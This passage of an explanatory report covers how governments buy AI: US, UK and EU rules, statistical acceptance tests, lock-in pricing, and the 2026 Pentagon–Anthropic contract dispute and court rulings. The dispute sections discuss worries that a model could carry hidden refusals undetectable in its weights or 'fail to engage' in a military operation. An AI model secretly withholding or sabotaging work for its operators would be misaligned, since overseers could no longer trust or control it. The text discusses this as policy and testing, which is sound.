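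A companion memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people, for instance by determining their access to public services. The National Law Review explains that agencies must ensure human oversight of these systems, offer people a remedy or an appeal, and stop using systems that do not comply. Under a December 2025 memo, contracts for language models must require truthful and ideologically neutral answers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Since March 2026, agencies have also had to make technology suppliers disclose prices and usage, information that agencies can share with each other, as Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy On Federal IT Transparency And Acquisition Oversight* (2026) describes.

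The most detailed American rules are in a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. The clause has applied since 19 October 2026 to new GSA purchases of language models that handle government data. GSA narrowed it after industry objections, so it no longer covers suppliers who only use AI in their own work, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

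Britain relies more on advice. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* summarise good practice, and buyers must also follow the Procurement Act 2023, which covers purchases begun since February 2025. In October 2026 an MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions what it had discussed with the government's digital and cyber specialists about buying AI. A minister replied that the department followed the guidelines and checked suppliers' security evidence (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026), but did not say whether any discussions took place.

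The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on public bodies. It treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for benefits. The authority must first assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights, then register its use, keep logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these systems. Kim and Kesari note that the EU also offers model contract clauses for different levels of risk.

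The strictest duties in the American and European rules apply to the benefits assistant if it decides claims, but probably not if it only explains the regulations. Even then, a claimant who reads "you do not qualify" may never apply, so the assistant can deprive people of money without making any official decision.

### Defining the need and studying the market

The ministry first has to decide who will use the assistant, what counts as a wrong answer, and how many wrong answers it can tolerate. Officials who don't know that chatbots can give wrong answers that sound confident may ask only for an "accurate" assistant, and they would struggle to show that a supplier had broken the contract.

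The Pentagon's Maven programme uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial images. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examines 13 American AI purchases in depth, the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, and began adding performance measures to later contracts.

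Market research should tell the ministry how well existing products do the job and what they would cost in full use. A supplier's demonstration is a poor guide because the supplier picks the questions. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to several chatbots and compared the replies with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were right, but the chatbots rarely replied that they did not know. One wrote that a person raising an orphan could claim Guardian's Allowance, a British benefit, only if the child had died. Smaller models often did about as well as large ones for less money. Developers have since replaced several of the models tested, so the error rates are out of date, but a ministry could repeat the exercise in a few weeks.

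Prices need the same scrutiny. The US Army received proposals to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the whole fleet, this came to more than $500 million a year, and the Army refused. A benefits ministry would have to multiply the price per question by the number of questions it expects, which will probably rise once people learn that the assistant also answers at night.

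### Choosing a route and a supplier

A ministry can run a full tender or order from a contract the government has already negotiated. Leaders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that ordinary contracts can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer new. Using an existing contract is much faster, but its terms may not suit AI. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used one to buy a system that helps towns write disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. FEMA could not require the supplier to keep testing and improving the system after the award. By February 2026 it had stopped using the system.

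A weakness in a shared contract also spreads to every government that uses it. In the data Kim and Kesari used, more than four in five American state AI contracts came through one cooperative scheme, in which a lead state negotiates terms that others adopt. If the lead state forgets to ask for a right to test, the states that adopt its terms won't have one either. Very small purchases can avoid scrutiny. Zick and colleagues describe a city that tried out AI parking cameras in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The trial covered one square, so it cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process.

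Britain has tried to broaden the quick route. Its AI purchasing system gives public bodies access to 598 suppliers, about 85 per cent of them small or medium-sized, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). That helps competition, but the ministry still has to distinguish between them. The same letter moved the deadline for promised improvements to AI purchasing from January to September 2026.

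Officials running a competition must know how to score bids. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs who were buying AI to help assess benefits claims told GAO that they struggled to set useful criteria because they had too few technical experts. Without such criteria, a well-written bid can beat a better product. Maven's managers later dealt with this sensibly by giving several companies small contracts and trying out their products before committing to a larger purchase. The benefits ministry could do the same, testing every product on the same set of questions, which no bidder has seen.

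### The acceptance test

Suppose the ministry decides that fewer than 5 per cent of answers may be wrong. Its staff draw questions at random from those that real claimants have asked, and benefits specialists mark the assistant's answers. If the true error rate were 5 per cent or more, the chance of getting n answers right in a row would be at most 0.95ⁿ. The ministry wants this chance to be below 5 per cent:

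0.95^58 ≈ 0.051

0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485

If an assistant handles 59 random test cases without an error, that is enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below 5 per cent. The required number of cases is the same whether the assistant will answer ten thousand questions or ten million. Engineers who simulate reactor accidents use the same arithmetic. If 59 randomly varied simulations all stay under a temperature limit, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible runs would too.

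The confidence figure describes the test, not the assistant. It means that an assistant with a 5 per cent error rate would pass less than one time in twenty. If ten such assistants competed, the chance that at least one would pass is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.9515^10). A ministry that tests many bidders should therefore test the winner again on fresh questions.

The 59-case test also rejects many good products, because a single mistake fails them. A longer test that tolerates a few errors gives the same protection and is fairer:

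| True error rate | Chance of passing 59 cases with no errors | Chance of passing 181 cases with at most 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

The extra 122 cases might take a specialist a few days to mark, which is cheap for a contract worth millions.

Both tests depend on accurate marking. If the specialists overlook a third of the errors, an assistant that is wrong 7.5 per cent of the time will appear to be wrong 5 per cent of the time. The tests also depend on keeping the questions secret, since a supplier who has seen them can prepare the answers. Vought's memo therefore says that suppliers should not have access to an agency's test data. It also says the data should resemble real use as closely as possible.

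An average error rate can also hide a group of people whom the assistant always fails. Suppose 2 per cent of questions come from people raising orphans, and the assistant gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 2 per cent, so it meets the ministry's standard, and even a perfect test would accept it. The standard is at fault, so the ministry has to name the groups that matter, set an error limit for each and test each with its own cases. This takes somebody who knows the benefits system as well as somebody who knows statistics.

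GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, had a more realistic trial than most. After a pilot, officials added it to the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it. Hargrove (2026) reports in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the following weeks and that it performed as well as in the pilot. Benefits were among the most common subjects. Officials announced the service in May, after watching how people used it without guidance.

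### Why a pass does not last

The 59 cases are evidence about one system answering one mix of questions. If the supplier replaces the model, the ministry has no evidence about the new system. The new model may be better on average but still fail on some questions that the old one answered correctly. Even changing the hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave can cause such errors.

A change of users spoils the result even if nobody touches the software. Say the assistant is wrong on 1 per cent of simple questions and 15 per cent of complicated ones. If a fifth of the test questions are complicated, its overall error rate is

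0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%

which is within the limit. Then Parliament changes the rules on disability payments, worried claimants write in, and half of the questions are complicated. The error rate becomes 8 per cent. The assistant may even cause such a shift itself, because people ask a chatbot things they would never have typed into a search box. Zick and colleagues give a similar example, in which pupils change how they write once they learn what an automatic essay marker rewards.

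FEMA used an AI system to judge storm damage from aerial photographs. The system had trouble telling different types of home apart, and staff expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues elsewhere who might use the same contract. FEMA renewed the contract for a year and had retired the system by February 2026.

Under the GSA clause, suppliers to the US government must now give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). That is enough time to repeat a 181-case test if the ministry has kept fresh questions and markers ready. Changes that make answers less accurate or weaken safeguards have a separate seven-day deadline, FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. This deadline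 seems to let the supplier give notice after the change. Suppliers can't give notice of a change in the users, so the ministry also needs to mark a random sample of live answers every month or so.

### The contract and the years after it

The contract has to include the right to retest the system, the right to see the results, and rights over data. FEMA could not share the damage assessments with state governments because it had failed to obtain the necessary rights at the start, when nobody had asked who else would need the assessments after a hurricane. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from three American states and found that 77 per cent were boilerplate, while only 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. These shares don't measure how good the clauses were, since one strong audit clause is worth more than ten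 weak ones, but they suggest that few buyers wrote their contracts with AI in mind.

The GSA clause fills several of these gaps. Under it, the government owns the data it puts in and gets out, and suppliers may not use that data to improve their products for others without permission. The government can test the model and suspend its use at any time. Vought's memo encourages agencies to demand a return to the previous version if a new one fails. That may be impossible for a supplier that has built the assistant on another company's model, because the model's developer can retire the old version. In that case, the GSA clause gives the supplier five working days to pass on the developer's notice and requires it to use its best efforts to provide the successor.

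Monitoring fails most often because nobody is assigned to do it. British MPs found that only 15 of the 6,000 staff in the government's commercial service manage technology suppliers full time, according to Civil Service World's *MPs ‘must wait’ for answers to concerns about departments’ tech procurement*. Buyers and sellers at a workshop described in techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* said that suppliers also switch on AI features in products customers already have, sometimes without the customer knowing. An official told Zick and colleagues about such a case, in which a welfare office bought software to help staff handle claims and the part that decided which claims they saw first turned out to be AI. None of the AI checks applied, because the office had not set out to buy AI.

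### Leaving

Before it signs a contract, the ministry should know what would make it end the contract and what it would keep afterward. The Department of Veterans Affairs did the first part well with a system that searched veterans' survey replies for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials dropped the system in January 2023, before full deployment, because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. But they did not record any lessons, although the department was buying other AI for the same purpose.

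Leaving a large system is harder. In June 2026 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that British public services depend on a few big suppliers and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". They wanted the government to use a break clause in the health service's data contract with the American company Palantir and to publish a costed exit plan by the end of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. In October the government agreed to write a strategy against lock-in but would neither promise nor rule out using the clause, as UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports. A costed exit plan would be useful even if the contract continued, because a supplier that knows its customer cannot leave has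 little reason to lower its price.

An agency sometimes has to stop using an AI system for reasons unrelated to how well it works. In early 2026, during the dispute over limits on military use, GSA ended its deal with Anthropic and the Trump administration told agencies to phase out the company's Claude models, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). An office whose assistant ran only on Claude would have had to rebuild it. GSA must have restored the deal later, because by October it was replacing that deal with a new one.

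### The one-dollar offers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI products to American federal agencies for $1, and Google offered its products for $0.47. The offers came through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates one price for the whole government. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

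The prices have since gone up. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced its flat fee with charges based on use (Robles 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Agencies pay half the normal rate until the end of 2028, with no minimum spending and no monthly fee per user. Anthropic followed in October with a 40 per cent discount, also with no minimum (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). If the discounts end and list prices stay the same, an agency's bill will double with OpenAI and rise by two-thirds with Anthropic.

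How much this matters depends on the cost of switching. As an invented example, suppose an agency has 10,000 staff who would each need eight hours, at $60 an hour, to adapt to another company's assistant, and that connecting the new assistant to the agency's systems costs $1.2 million. Switching would then cost $6 million, or about $2.7 million a year over the 27 months of the OpenAI deal. The company could charge that much more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving, so it could benefit from charging only a dollar to win the agency as a customer.

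There is a reasonable case for the offers, however. An agency could try all three products for a few dollars and learn more than it would from reading brochures. A NASA procurement official said the deals had been tremendous for proving value. Charging by use with no minimum also makes it easy to run two suppliers side by side. GSA's platform, USAi, gives agencies several companies' models in one place, and its staff keep testing new versions to see whether they justify their often much higher prices. An agency that works this way is much less vulnerable to a price rise.

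GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.6 billion in savings, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). The real savings are probably smaller, because the figure presumably compares the offers with list prices, and many agencies would have bought less or nothing at those prices. The larger problem may be that an agency has little reason to run a competition for a one-dollar purchase, so it can end up with thousands of regular users of an assistant that it never tested against another. It makes sense for agencies to hold that competition now, while the discounts last and before staff have built years of work around one product.

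### Whether checklists are worth the experts' time

According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?*, British public bodies awarded 521 AI contracts in 2025, worth £1.17 billion in total and about £2.2 million each on average. The total was twice that of the year before. The organisation, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, advises governments to teach purchasing staff the basics of AI, involve technical staff from the start and buy results instead of a particular technology. GAO's main finding was that the Pentagon, GSA and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs did not systematically record what they learned from AI purchases, so each team had to work things out for itself. All four agreed to start recording these lessons. GAO's 13 cases are not a representative sample, but officials at all five agencies it interviewed complained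 of a shortage of experts.

Checklists are the usual answer to such shortages, and they protect people when they prompt a question nobody would have asked. An item about checking a sample of decisions by hand might have caught the errors of Michigan's fraud detector. A small town can also copy standard clauses for free. But someone still has to judge the answers. Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard laboratory to find ways of obeying one international checklist while defeating its purpose, and the researchers found several. For example, a supplier could say that its system was too complex to explain, and an official without technical training might accept this even where a simple, readable model would have been just as accurate. Yet if experts have to read every form, they have less time to test the products that could do serious harm.

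San José, California, first sorts AI purchases by risk. Its privacy office approves low-risk systems quickly and keeps full reviews for high-risk ones. Suppose an agency buys 100 AI products a year, ten of them risky, and an expert needs half a day for a first look and ten days for a full review. Fully reviewing every product would take 1,000 days, more than four people's work for a year. Sorting them all and fully reviewing only the risky ten would take 150 days, less than one person's work for a year.

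The sorting can go wrong, though. One official in charge of AI purchasing told Zick and colleagues that departments asked most often whether their system was risky enough to need a review. Buyers would find it easier to say who would lose money, care or liberty if the system were wrong, and whether those people would find out. If the benefits assistant were wrong, claimants would be the ones to lose out and they probably wouldn't find out, so it should go to the experts however low its price.

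## Contract terms as AI policy: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Buyers often struggle to get enough terms into an AI contract, but in early 2026 the Pentagon was trying to remove two from its contract with Anthropic. The company would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person involved. Congress had left large gaps in the law on both uses, so a supplier's contract was setting some of the limits that legislation could have set.

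### The contract and the demand

The undisputed facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

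That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause the supplier can object to a use only if the law forbids it, and the government's own lawyers are the first to judge whether it does.

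Anthropic's chief executive explained his refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, a use the law did not anticipate. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He said today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets alone, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Better models would therefore resolve his objection to autonomous weapons while making the surveillance problem worse.

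### Four days in February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

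Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. Judge Lin later largely agreed. The threats are not strictly inconsistent, since a government could depend on a supplier it distrusts. But they would have required opposite actions, and nobody at the meeting said Claude was unsafe or insecure.

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no business that works with the military could do business with Anthropic, but he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Agencies complied quickly. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model,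 and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons plants paused work that used one.

The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

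OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. The extracts it published allow all lawful purposes and state that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud and keep control of its safety filters. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that these filters were "safety theater". Anthropic later published his apology for the memo.

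Amodei's criticism seems fair on weapons, because OpenAI's clause mostly repeats rules that the Pentagon can rewrite. It seems less fair on surveillance, because the added wording is stricter on paper than "any lawful use", even if the word "intentional" leaves much open to interpretation. The Pentagon therefore accepted from OpenAI a limit fairly close to one it had just punished Anthropic for demanding.

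### What each legal tool permits

| Tool | What it lets the government do | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing law | Choose another supplier or end a contract | Available throughout |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | Hegseth threatened to use it |
| Section 3252 of the defence code | Keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them | A California court struck down the designation |
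| Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law | Exclude a supplier if "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" its information technology | An appeals court upheld the designation |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Nothing, since the government conceded that no statute allowed it | The California court struck it down |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and the government used it in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors. No court has ruled on whether the government could use the act to force an AI company to drop its limits on how customers use its models. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could argue that it has never supplied an unrestricted Claude. The government could answer that the software is the same and only the contract differs.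 That argument would be strong if Claude Gov already did what the Pentagon wanted, and much weaker if Anthropic had to train a new model.

The supply-chain laws deal with a different fear. Congress wrote section 3252 because it worried that suppliers' parts might bring counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. Both laws let the Pentagon skip some of the usual protections for contractors, since secrecy and speed make sense against a foreign spy agency.

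### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on 9 March, because a company must challenge each kind of designation in a different court. Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, which is probably why Anthropic still had a government-wide sales deal to renegotiate in October. But on 8 April the Washington appeals court left the section 4713 designation in force while it heard the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

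On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She relied heavily on the officials' own words, including Michael's memo, which said that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because it was dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, because this one came from the official negotiating the contract.

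On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority noted that Section 4713 refers to "any person", not an adversary, and held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

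Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Her objection is strong, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that alone makes a supplier a risk, the government could designate any of them, and in practice it would designate whichever one it had quarrelled with.

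The rulings apply different statutes, so they do not directly conflict, and the appeals majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Commentary that mentions only the California ruling leaves out the appeals ruling, which still binds the company. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

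Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government asked the full court to refuse. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, though the dissent should help Anthropic.

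### Who should set the limits

Like Luckey, the Pentagon argues that elected leaders, not company executives, should make these decisions. A commander also needs to know in advance what a tool will do. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military already relies on. Michael gave an example from a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. If his account is accurate, that arrangement would work poorly in a war.

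Anthropic denies wanting any part in operational decisions and says it cares only about two broad categories of use. Its case rests on a seller's right to refuse work, which Wiblin also defends. The company also knows its product better than the customer does, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

Patel and Wiblin share a middle position, that the Pentagon should simply have bought from another company. Hegseth mentioned his other suppliers, Amodei wrote that choosing contractors was the Pentagon's prerogative, and Judge Lin stressed that her ruling did not take that choice away. The government's best reply is that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell it. But ordinary purchasing rules give agencies ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and Judge Lin found no sign that officials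 had considered them.

The most sensible solution to the Pentagon's problem is to buy from a different supplier, but that would do nothing to prevent surveillance. As Patel warned, another company would soon sell a model that could carry it out.

### Who could check the reliability claim

Hardly anyone in the dispute examined whether Claude was good enough for autonomous weapons, although a test could have settled much of that question. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, and he says it did not accept. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Nothing in Judge Lin's account suggests that anyone had tested Claude's ability to select targets.

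The testing would be large but not impossible. By the arithmetic behind the benefits assistant's 59-case test, the Pentagon would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a weapon would choose a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks:

0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05

The trials would have to resemble combat, with an enemy trying to fool the system, and testers would have to repeat them for each new model. Congress set up an independent office in the Pentagon in 1983 to test weapons in realistic conditions. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025, so when Amodei made his claim, fewer of the people best placed to check it remained.

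The government also got a basic technical fact wrong when Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic can neither access it nor see what the Pentagon asks it. Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March but had dropped it by 24 March. The officials who install and test these models could presumably have corrected the memo quickly.

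The rest of the argument was more serious. Anthropic trains the next model, and nobody can detect a hidden refusal by inspecting the weights. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court considered this sufficient. The Pentagon decides whether to install a new model, so it can test first and keep the old one if the new one fails. That protects it only as far as the tests are good, and each time it rejects a new model, it is left with an older one than its rivals may have.

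### What dependence did to the bargaining

A party's bargaining power depends on how well it would do without a deal. Losing the July agreement would have done Anthropic little harm, since it was worth at most $100 million a year, roughly what the company was spending on compute and infrastructure every day by the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon had more to lose in the short run, because Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on its classified networks and replacing Claude would take months.

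That imbalance helps explain why officials reached for penalties that affected Anthropic's other customers. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the most it could earn from the agreement in a year. In February an official told Axios that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand", Scientific American reported.

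Such a threat may work once, but it makes later purchases harder. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing. A company that sells mostly to private customers might decide that a small government contract is not worth the risk, which would leave agencies with fewer suppliers and less bargaining power. Agencies would be better protected if they settled the permitted uses before signing, kept a second supplier's model tested and running, and wrote the handover into the contract. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits for about two years before deciding that they were unacceptable.

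### How the United States limits its nuclear contractors

Private contractors still run the plants that make American nuclear weapons, but they have no say over how the weapons are used. At Pantex in Texas, a contractor's employees assemble and dismantle warheads. The government owns the site and the weapons, authorises the contractor's work, approves its safety analysis and can cut its fee after a serious failure. The government can also replace the contractor, as it did at Pantex in 2024, when the plant and most of the workforce stayed, so a contractor that demanded a veto over targets would lose the contract.

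Contractors do have a protected way to say whether the weapons work. The directors of the three weapons laboratories, who are contractors' employees, must report each year on whether the warheads are safe and reliable. The secretaries of defense and energy must pass these reports to the president unchanged, and the president sends them to Congress. Workers can also stop a task they think is dangerous.

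This division would separate Anthropic's two objections. The claim that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons is the kind of judgement that a laboratory director must report, and the Pentagon would have to answer it with evidence. The objection to surveillance concerns how the government uses something that works, and a nuclear contractor has no standing to raise it. A reporting duty like the directors' could probably apply to AI suppliers even without public ownership. The rest of the arrangement could not, because the government does not own Claude, and Anthropic has other customers and can refuse the work.

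### Contracts in place of laws

A contract can fill a gap in the law quickly, and the people who write it may understand the product better than legislators do. But it is a weak protection for the public. It binds only one supplier's customer, and only until the contract ends. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so its ban on surveillance depended on the Pentagon's good faith, and an American under surveillance would almost certainly have no right to sue under the contract. The replacement supplier may agree to different terms, as OpenAI did the same day.

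A contract term allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limits to the law, which is the right place for them in a democracy if the law is adequate. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is a Pentagon directive that requires senior review, realistic testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, so the Pentagon, as the customer, controls much of what "lawful" means. On surveillance, the House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies buying Americans' data without a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it.
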